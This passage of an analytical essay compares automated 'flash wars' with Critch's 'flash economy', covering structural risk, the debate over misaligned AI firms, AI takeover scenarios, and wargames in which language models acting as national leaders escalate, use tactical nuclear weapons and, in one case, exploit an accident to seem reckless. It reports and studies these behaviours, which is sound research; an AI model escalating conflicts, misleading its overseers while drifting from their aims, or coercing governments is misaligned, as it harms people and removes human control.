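| Low-flying anti-ship missile | 25 km at 300 m/s | 83 seconds | none |
| Small armed drone | 1 km at 25 m/s | 40 seconds | none |
| Laser | 5 km at the speed of light | far less than a second | none |
| Malicious code | over a network | often less than a second | none |

The pressure to remove people from decisions is therefore concentrated in cyber operations, short-range fights and directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a laser or microwave beam. An exchange of intercontinental missiles puts much less of this pressure on a government, although it would be far more destructive.

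The 2026 war with Iran fits this view. Singer cites a military analysis that called it a "90-second war" that went on for months. Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found and destroyed them, so seconds mattered in each encounter, but the war as a whole was slow enough for governments to follow. The war is weaker evidence on whether machines can start a war, since leaders had already chosen to fight this one.

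A defender's time for thought begins when it detects a weapon, which may be long after launch, and this is a difficulty for the argument. Hypersonic glide weapons are not much faster than intercontinental missiles, but they can manoeuvre around sensors. If the defender in the example detected the attack after 20 minutes instead of 3, it would have only 3 minutes to think. Singer estimates that such weapons cut the traditional window of 15 to 30 minutes to under 10 minutes. He adds that leaders under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. In his AI Frontiers article, Singer recommends that arms control focus more on weapons that shorten deliberation, such as hypersonic missiles, and less on the risk of AI launching a nuclear strike.

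A fast conflict can also spill over into a slow one, as when a cyber tool strays into a rival's nuclear networks. Missiles would still take half an hour to arrive, but the rival's leaders would have less reason to trust their warning systems and might not want to wait.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, wanted to know whether the drone's lack of a crew explained the difference.

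He recruited 28 people with military experience and ran seven wargames, each with one team of three to five players. The teams acted as American military planners in a crisis between Dakastan, a fictional US ally, and its fictional neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

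None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Players joked about sending Katunia a bill. In one of the crewed-aircraft games, an army colonel said that "the gloves are off". Two of the three crewed-aircraft teams sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

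Seven games is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance. But if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed-aircraft group. He also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they favoured milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot was captured or rescued.

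People seem to respond with less force to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, so an exchange between drones could die down where one between crewed aircraft would escalate.

The restraint, however, came from the players. A defence system that counts incoming shots would not respond more mildly to the loss of a drone unless its designers had programmed it to. Both aircraft in the scenario were also under human control, and the players faced a scripted crisis with no opposing team. The wargames are therefore better evidence of what leaders might do after an automated clash than of what machines would do during it.

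Even then, leaders might lose much more than a single Predator. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could provoke stronger responses, especially if a country could no longer carry out its operations, and that countries with small fleets may reach that point sooner. Two swarms could inflict such losses in minutes. If they also hit a crewed ship or a barracks, leaders would face the same situation as the teams that recommended strikes.

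Leaders may also attack first more often when only drones are at risk. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, which leads to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Space Daily quotes him as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These extra options let leaders respond without killing anyone, but they also give two automated systems more occasions to interact.

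*War Is from Mars* is less optimistic about what happens when no soldiers are at risk. Fighting normally shows how much each side is prepared to suffer, but sending robots reveals little about a country's resolve. Its enemy may try to find out by attacking civilians, fighting in places without robots or prolonging the war. If so, drones could calm the first incident but make the later conflict worse, though this escalation would be slow and would result from leaders' decisions.

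### Ammunition, fuel and range

Without people to resupply them, automated systems in an escalation loop can use only the weapons already loaded, fuelled and within reach. This is why both sides in the earlier example ran out of missiles after little more than a minute.

Suppose Blue and Red each have 200 armed drones at a border, and each drone carries 5 kilograms of explosive. However fast the exchange grows, the two sides can deliver at most 2 tonnes between them. That could kill many people near the border, but a drone with a range of 20 kilometres can't reach a capital 300 kilometres away. Drones that stay in the air also run out of fuel or battery power. To continue, crews have to bring up more weapons, reload launchers and move units, which takes hours and usually requires orders, so commanders can refuse to go on.

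The limit is much higher if many units share a trigger. A clash at one border post stays small if only the drones there respond, but an order to the whole front could commit every loaded weapon on it. The drone fleets in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario could cause enormous destruction before anyone had to reload, and automated factories might then replace what the drones used up.

Ammunition limits do little to restrain cyberattacks because copying a program costs almost nothing. An automated attack can still run out of vulnerable computers, or stop working once defenders fix the flaw it exploits, but it may have crossed many borders by then. Nuclear arsenals are also finite, but Singer puts them at about 3,700 American warheads and 600 Chinese ones, and using even a small fraction of either would be catastrophic. The safeguard against nuclear escalation therefore has to be the political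 refusal to delegate the decision to launch.

Physical limits make it likely that an automated exchange of conventional weapons would end before it became a large war, but leaders might still escalate afterwards. Blue's commander might learn within ten minutes that the border force had used all its drones, that 60 soldiers were dead and that Red still had bombers in reserve. Blue's leaders would then have time to call Red, but they would also have to account for the casualties and deal with a gap in their defences. If they ordered an air raid that night, they would have chosen to widen the war, as the sceptics say leaders do, but in a situation that their machines had created.

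## Whether a flash war and a flash economy are the same kind of process

Critch sees a flash war and a flash economy as two cases of one process. He thinks some situations push whoever is in charge towards the same result, so in both war and business he gives less weight to leaders' decisions, which sceptics of flash war consider very important. The comparison works well for the period when governments and firms hand control to machines, but less well for what happens afterwards.

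### Critch's causal argument

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* makes the case with stories that differ in a few details and end the same way. In one of the slower economic stories, governments do respond, demanding regular reports on how automated firms spend their money and how society benefits. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence.

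Critch argues that the two processes end the same way because every party is under pressure, from competition to produce in the economy and from the deterrence of threats with threats in war. A firm that keeps its slow human managers loses business to firms that have replaced theirs, and if a regulator closes one automated firm, others can take its customers. A country that gives up its threat of retaliation while its rival stays armed becomes easier to attack, so its next government has a reason to bring the threat back.

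Individual systems still matter on this account. Critch compares the two kinds of explanation to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. He wants to give each system a strong preference against human extinction, and also to reduce the pressure by weakening competition and giving the parties more cooperative ways to deal with each other. He accepts that more reliable sensors would make a flash war less likely, but he also counts distrust and the lack of any means of de-escalation among its causes. He says more work is needed to establish what level of competition would be tolerable.

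The argument's weakest claim is that putting people back in the loop changes nothing. The delegates in version 1b are under orders to retaliate. An officer who was free to call the warning a malfunction, as Petrov was, might have saved everyone. Company directors in the economic stories have no such orders, but they expect to lose business if they slow their software down. People in the loop can therefore help only if they are free to refuse and can afford any business they lose by refusing. Critch also wrote all the versions, so their matching endings illustrate his claim without testing it.

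The two pressures also lead to disaster in different ways. Competition moves the economy a little further towards automation every month, whereas deterrence can keep the peace for decades until a sensor fails or a leader miscalculates. Suppose two automated arsenals have a 1 percent chance each year of starting a war through a false alarm. The chance of at least one such war in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. If engineers halved the annual risk, that chance would fall to about 22 percent. Making one firm's software more reliable would hardly delay a flash economy, since other firms would keep automating. In the military case, the build-up of automated threats is hard to stop, but whether war breaks out still depends on luck.

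### Structural risk

Critch relates his idea to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They objected to the usual division of AI risks into misuse, in which people use a system unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. A structural risk arises because a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. It can cause harm even if everyone is competent and well-meaning and every machine works.

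One example is the outbreak of the First World War. According to a prominent interpretation, Europe's railway schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but the schedules left leaders with fewer cautious options. Historians still argue about how much this mattered.

One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask how much it would fall if a single person or company behaved differently. If it would hardly fall, it makes sense to look at the wider situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

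Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like a simple accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same incentives.

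Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the idea to economic as well as military harms, including monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy alongside nuclear crises and cyber conflict. They also point out that rival nations have sometimes changed a dangerous situation together. They give a military example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and an industrial one, the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

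*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes one form of the idea as essentially the same as Critch's robust agent-agnostic process. Critch sees a difference in emphasis, because he thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the control loops that keep such a process going.

The fact that both cases are called structural risks is only modest support for treating them alike. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries, and that incentives play some part in almost any disaster. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, has since divided structural risks into three interrelated categories, which suggests that the original category was too broad to identify a single mechanism.

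The label "structural" can also obscure responsibility. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said the word suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This fits a flash economy, in which thousands of companies sign contracts that are each reasonable, but it fits a flash war less well because a few identifiable governments chose to automate their retaliation.

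### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The American economist Thomas Schelling described a more specific mechanism in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both may want only for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

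Between two armed states, the fear can grow as follows:

1. Blue and Red both prefer peace, but if there is going to be a war, each would rather strike first than be struck first.
2. Blue thinks there is a small chance that Red will attack for reasons of its own.
3. Blue realises that Red has the same worry about Blue and might attack out of fear, so Blue now thinks an attack is more likely.
4. Red reasons in the same way, and Blue knows it, which makes both sides more afraid.
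5. If one side becomes afraid enough, attacking looks safer than waiting.

How much a state must fear an attack before it strikes first depends on what a first strike would achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that Blue would lose 100 units if Red struck first, 60 if Blue struck first, because Red could still retaliate, and nothing if neither attacked. If the probability that Red will attack is p, Blue's expected loss from waiting is 100p, so Blue does better by striking first only if p is above 0.6. If new sensors then allow Blue to find and destroy most of Red's missiles, Blue might lose only 20 by striking first, and the threshold would fall to 0.2.

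Say Blue thinks there is a 15 percent chance that Red will attack for reasons of its own. This is below both thresholds. But Blue also thinks that if Red has no such reasons, there is a 10 percent chance that it will attack out of fear. The total is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235.

Blue still waits with the higher threshold but attacks with the lower one, even though it would have stayed at peace if it had not worried about Red's fear.

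Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about AI that could track missiles and submarines. They argue that even a defensive government might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis if it thought its nuclear forces were vulnerable. AI would then raise the risk of war even if no autonomous weapons were used. The defence publication War on the Rocks also applies Schelling's ideas to AI, and points to faster decisions, vulnerable networks and misinformation.

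In the automated loop between Blue's and Red's border weapons, each side responds to what the other has done. Schelling's mechanism, by contrast, can start before anyone has fired. It can also lead to restraint, since each side would hold its fire if it trusted the other to do the same.

Reassurance would not remove a firm's reason to automate. Directors do automate partly because they expect their competitors to, but a firm that can cut its costs usually gains from doing so whatever its competitors do. A director who learned that no competitor was planning to automate would have an even better chance to get ahead. The firms' situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, and so is a government's decision to pre-delegate force in peacetime. A flash war and a flash economy therefore look most alike while the parties are still building their automated systems. In a crisis, reassurance alone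 may be enough for two governments, while firms would need an enforceable agreement.

### The objection that misaligned goals do the damage

An AI system is aligned with its owner to the extent that it does what the owner wants. In the comments on Critch's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that competition can't explain the catastrophe in the economic stories unless the AI systems are also misaligned.

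A firm aligned with its owners could also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce about as efficiently as possible. It would survive the same competition and use its earnings to benefit its owners. Competition explains why firms produce and invest so much, but not why people stop receiving the proceeds. Christiano asked what an aligned chief executive would be doing while food and oxygen ran out. The executive should put as much effort into securing the oxygen the firm's owners needed as other firms put into factories, and should tell the board what was happening while there was still time to cooperate.

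Critch might answer that firms that spend money on people fall behind those that reinvest everything. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. He imagined one owner who saves 95 percent of their resources while everyone else saves 99 percent. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. That growth takes about 13 doublings, so if the owner falls 4 percent behind with each one, their share drops to about 59 percent of its original size (0.96^13), which roughly matches his estimate. The owner would still be thousands of times richer than at the start, and keeping people safe and comfortable would take far less than 5 percent of such an economy.

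Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small imperfections add up. A system that is 99.99 percent reliable on each of a million independent decisions has almost no chance of getting them all right. He then described how a well-aligned company could drift. At first, its automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to hold fewer. It may warn that it will then serve the directors less well, but they tell it to go ahead because their competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make agreement harder.

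Christiano did not accept that this company was well aligned. He considered it a typical case of misalignment, because it kept its directors happy with each decision while moving further from what they really wanted. He also doubted Critch's suggestion that the production-minded parts of rival societies would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose out to a manufacturer that sold them. Critch answered that two firms could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this does not explain why firms would be better at such agreements than governments are.

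Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price while poisoning the society its shareholders live in. Software that faithfully maximised the share price could therefore harm the owners and everyone else, even if it had no exotic goal of its own. This supports Critch's case, although governments already have experience regulating pollution.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for more than two-fifths of the world economy. He thought they were few enough to bargain with one another and powerful enough to force companies to slow down, and that they would have strong reason to act if their AI advisers honestly warned them that they were about to die. Critch was less confident. His personal judgement in 2021 was that there was a 10 percent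 or greater chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3 percent.

The disagreement narrowed when Shah summarised the essay for a newsletter. He wrote that the story would no longer be very plausible if people solved either alignment or coordination, and Critch agreed. Competition can explain why the boards stop checking on their software, but the lack of checks would do much less harm if nothing were wrong with the software's goals.

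### Whether the objection applies to war

Christiano's argument relies on the owners being among the victims. A firm that destroys the air its owners breathe has clearly failed them. But a weapon can do exactly what its owner wants by killing someone else, and the owner's enemy may have a weapon that is just as well controlled.

In version 1a of Critch's flash war, both systems have the goals their governments gave them. The fault in Country A's system is in its detection, so aligning the system better with its orders would not change the outcome. Christiano himself thought war between blocs was one of the most obvious ways competition could do harm even among aligned systems.

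*How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* reflects the same difference. It defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. The seven prominent scenarios it compares include the flash economy but not the flash war, which could kill people without any AI system ending up in charge.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for war if alignment means more than obedience. A capable adviser that cared about its government's survival would warn against a policy of automatic annihilation before anyone adopted it. One commenter therefore proposed a flash war in which the systems are aligned but bargain badly. They recommend hair-trigger commitments that they mistakenly predict will be safe, and leaders trust them too much.

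Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal to be reasonably good at forecasting the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system perform well at other tasks and wrongly assume it was good at this one too. Even if they could take back control, they might be afraid to do so during a fast war. This seems a fair answer for weapons that have never been used against their opponents in battle. It is less convincing for a nuclear launch, which leaders have strong reasons to control themselves.

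Solving alignment would remove much of the danger in Critch's economic stories, but less of the danger in his military ones. In the economy, nearly everybody wants roughly the same things from the machines. Rival governments want some things that only one of them can have, so their machines would conflict even if each did what its government wanted.

### The two compared point by point

The table compares a flash war between two states with the flash economy in Critch's story.

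| | Flash war | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A false alarm, a crossed red line or fear of attack | No single event: a new product, then many profitable deals |
| Tempo | Seconds or minutes per exchange | Months |
| When harm becomes visible | Almost at once | In the second year, after many months of benefits |
| Who wants it to stop | Usually both governments, once they understand it | Almost nobody at first, and later almost everybody |
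| Number of parties | Two governments, perhaps with allies | Dozens of DAOs and almost every major company |
| Who has authority to halt it | Each government, but only over its own forces | Each government, but only over firms it can reach |
| Whether people can undo it | A ceasefire can end the fighting but not reverse the deaths; after a nuclear exchange there may be little left to save | Possible while firms can still cancel contracts; very hard once people depend on the DAOs for food and housing |

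The main difference is when people have both a reason to intervene and the ability to do so. In a flash war, the damage is obvious and both sides would normally want to end it, but they may have only minutes. In the flash economy, people have months in which they could act but little reason to, and by the time they have a reason, they no longer can.

Several details in Critch's story make an early alarm less likely. The DAOs choose news articles that show them in a good light, and the public feels that humanity has "won the lottery" with technology. Some religious leaders call the new goods a miracle. In his slower stories, even people who see the danger struggle to bring a case to court, because antitrust law mainly covers harm to consumers, who are receiving excellent products at very low prices.

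This contentment is an assumption, and it may be too optimistic. In the story, workers who lose their jobs get good severance packages, and homeowners get presents when house prices fall. Real firms might do neither, in which case mass unemployment would provoke opposition much earlier, and that alone might lead a government to slow automation down. But protesters would probably demand jobs or compensation, and a government could satisfy them with money from the automated firms, which would make it more dependent on those firms.

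A flash war and a flash economy also differ in who has authority over them. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, a country has legislatures, agencies and courts that can impose rules on everyone within it, while no comparable body has authority over rival states. A flash economy should therefore be easier to control than a flash war as long as it stays within one country. Control becomes harder when firms can move to places with looser rules. In the version of the flash economy in which governments demand reports, some people eventually ask them to shut the automated companies down, but the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

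The contrast between flash wars and flash economies does not fully hold for every flash war. Domestic politics helps to prolong Critch and Tsimerman's drone war, which gives it some of the political difficulty of a flash economy, although the war is obviously bad.

### Where the two stories meet

The flash economy stops being purely economic when the DAOs send armed drones to threaten leaders into nuclear disarmament. The resulting deal also deprives governments of the most powerful weapons they might later have used against the DAOs.

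Rivalry between the DAOs then becomes partly military. Three DAOs divide up the planet after one of them starts to expand faster than the others, and each fortifies its sector in case of a future war. Competition to produce has led them to deter one another with threats, as the two countries do in the flash war. The defences each DAO builds against its rivals also make it harder for people to shut down its factories.

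The three DAOs agree on a way to avoid war, which the governments in the flash-war stories never do. People gain little from the agreement because they have nothing left to bargain with. If the deal failed, they would live among the factories and fortifications of three organisations at war.

Economic changes can also lead to a war between states, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, where automation weakens trade ties. This could happen even if every firm remained under human control and did exactly what its owners wanted.

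## What wargames and past incidents show

Nobody has observed a flash war, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have run wargames, first with human players and later with AI models, to test whether automated rivals escalate a crisis. The evidence on whether people could stop the escalation comes mostly from real incidents in which soldiers had little time to decide whether a machine was right.

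### RAND's game of autonomous rivals

Yuna Wong, lead author of RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), and her team used a wargame to explore whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if militaries made decisions that fast. Wong described the scenario in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems.

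RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its game. Wong said that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The fighting eventually killed people, which she recalled "really raised the temperature". Her team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care, which is roughly how Lin-Greenberg's players reacted to losing a drone.

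Lin-Greenberg's players likewise recommended strikes only when a crew had died. According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), however, it is still unclear how unmanned weapons affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force.

The players also switched their systems between autonomous settings during the conflict to show resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. This gave them a reason to pre-delegate force that had little to do with reacting faster than the enemy. As in Horowitz's imagined blockade of Cuba, automation may make a threat more believable, but the players were giving up control at the most dangerous time. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If Blue returned its weapons to human control as a conciliatory gesture, Red's weapons might not react.

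RAND calls the report exploratory, and the game has limits as evidence. People can't play at machine speed, so the machines' reactions must have come from rules or from the organisers' judgement. If the rules made machines return fire immediately, the fast escalation was partly an assumption of the game. One scenario also can't show whether the same crisis would have escalated with slower weapons. The players' behaviour is better evidence, including their surprise at what happened and their willingness to give the machines more autonomy.

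### Not knowing the rival's algorithms

CSIS complained that claims about AI and instability were untested and rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. In early 2023 it ran two games as a randomised experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, acted for Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. Some players received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the others knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

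Purple's moves were scripted and became more violent over three rounds. In the second round, its missiles hit two bases in the allied country and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's own airfields, satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their first responses or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was, though their styles may have differed. In the first round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of response ten times, while the other group chose it four times and more often probed Purple with medium-strength measures. In the third round, the players who didn't understand Purple's AI hit back harder, and the difference was statistically significant. They still didn't use nuclear weapons, and they argued that hitting back harder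 would end the crisis.

Both groups in the CSIS experiment faced a rival with AI, so comparing them can't support CSIS's view that the results are evidence against AI being inherently escalatory. CSIS itself suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. The experiment does suggest that secrecy about algorithms can raise the response ratio of the people in charge. This is awkward for militaries, which have good reasons to keep their algorithms secret.

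### Language models as national leaders

Experts are expensive and can play only a few games, so researchers have also used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which eight copies of the same model led eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Every nation could take up to three actions per turn, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The team tested five models in three opening situations, ten times per combination, for a total of 150 games.

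They scored each action by severity, giving −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, even when no nation had attacked another before the game began, and none later de-escalated to a statistically significant degree. GPT-3.5's average score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 when there was no initial attack. In some games, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn.

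Models that had gone through safety training rarely used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent or less of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training. Rivera and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept. They had also given some nations the aim of changing the world order, so even the "neutral" scenario began with a source of conflict.

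These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis scenario to 48 teams of national security experts (214 people) and to teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfires, causing casualties among the militia. Finally, the team plans for China's reaction.

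GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use the AI weapon for targeting. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalating the crisis. Describing every member of a team as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to any of the models' choices.

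Of the expert teams that made de-escalatory choices in the first move, about 65 percent made aggressive ones after the misfire, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. Replacing software with people might make a crisis like this one somewhat less violent, but many people would still escalate.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

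At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. In total, 32 of the 42 sides in the tournament used them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its level of violence only about a quarter of the time.

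Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about the change. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had intensified an already severe choice. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

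An accident is therefore more dangerous if the two sides have already climbed most of the escalation ladder. Some models also tried to benefit from their own accidents. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use this reputation to secure the territory it had gained. Real governments have sometimes handled accidents more calmly, as when India mistakenly fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022 and Pakistan did not fire back.

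GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, but in all eight of its appearances in games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The opponent also mattered. When each model played a copy of itself, Claude's game ended after 7 turns and Gemini's after 9, while GPT-5.2's lasted the full 40. Each model played only one such game, but the contrast fits the idea that escalation depends on how both sides respond. A model that looks restrained against itself may still end up in a violent exchange with a different opponent.

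### Why the models escalate

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) doubt that the tendency to escalate lies in the models. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They expected the crisis to escalate, but it didn't, though the nations did carry out nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the nations still found a way out of the crisis. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

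They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe any move, while Payne's had to pick from a menu, so it is unclear which difference mattered. But if a model escalates mainly when its instructions make winning the goal, the people who write those instructions have more influence over the danger than Payne's results might suggest. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law made a similar assumption when it warned about software that maximises the chance of victory.

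Another possible explanation is the training data. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, point out that models learn from texts with far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. Rivera and colleagues had suggested much the same. League and Dawson saw a model rely on its training texts in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game.

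To separate these explanations, they propose a few hundred games with one model and one scenario. The games would vary whether players choose their own goals or receive them, and whether they pick moves from a menu or move freely. Running many games with one model measures that model more precisely but can't reveal a bias that affects every game, so they propose comparing several models next. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

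### What a turn leaves out

All of these studies measure what models choose when it is their turn. They leave out what happens when responses outrun people.

GPT-3.5's escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 over the 14 turns of Rivera and colleagues' simulation, or roughly 7 percent per turn if growth was steady. That rise would take two weeks if each turn were a day, leaving a government plenty of time to intervene, but only about half a minute if each turn were two seconds. The simulated choices would be identical either way, because the program waits for every nation to move and nobody is trying to stop the escalation. Rivera and colleagues list the assumption that actions occur "without delay" as a simplification.

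Payne's games have the same limitation. Both sides choose simultaneously, so each has to predict the other's next move and can respond only on the following turn. His deadlines don't test speed either, because a model that knows the game will end on turn 12 can still take as long as it needs for each move.

The language models also reason in writing, for instance about their reputation, before they act, whereas a border defence in a flash-war scenario fires when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The studies are therefore more relevant to software that might advise a president than to software that might control a drone swarm. They give reasons to distrust such advisory software, but their results vary too much with the model, the goal and the deadline to provide a realistic response ratio.

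### Patriot crews in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and can fire at them by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to an inquiry summary published by Britain's Ministry of Defence in 2004, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how the aircraft was flying. The battery received no identification signal from the Tornado, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing both men on board the aircraft. The inquiry found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that the software would probably have reclassified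 the aircraft if the crew had waited.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the battery had received what looked like the track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, the system fired. People had taken part in the decision, but the officer had not given an order to shoot.

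In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It judged the system a success against Iraqi missiles, but noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in airspace that Patriots were watching. It estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations and the software wrongly identified a target only once in a million, it would still have made two mistakes. A military could consider that error rate excellent in testing and still be shocked by the result in a war.

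Both fatal cases show that a person in or on the loop may provide little protection. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the operators had doubted their screen a little longer. But the operators thought a missile was coming towards them, and waiting would have been the wrong choice if they had been right. The Patriot followed fixed rules. Horowitz and colleagues note that such systems often do well in predictable settings but poorly in new ones, where an operator's doubt is most useful.

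Neither shootdown led to escalation, because the victims were on the same side. A third incident that March came closer to an escalatory loop. A Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy air defence and destroyed the radar with a missile, though nobody was hurt. An automated system had appeared hostile, and a person had responded with force before establishing who was responsible. If the battery had belonged to a rival state during a crisis, its commanders would have had to decide how to respond to an attack.

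### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning of missile launches as a malfunction, the best-known case of a person refusing to trust a machine. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warning.

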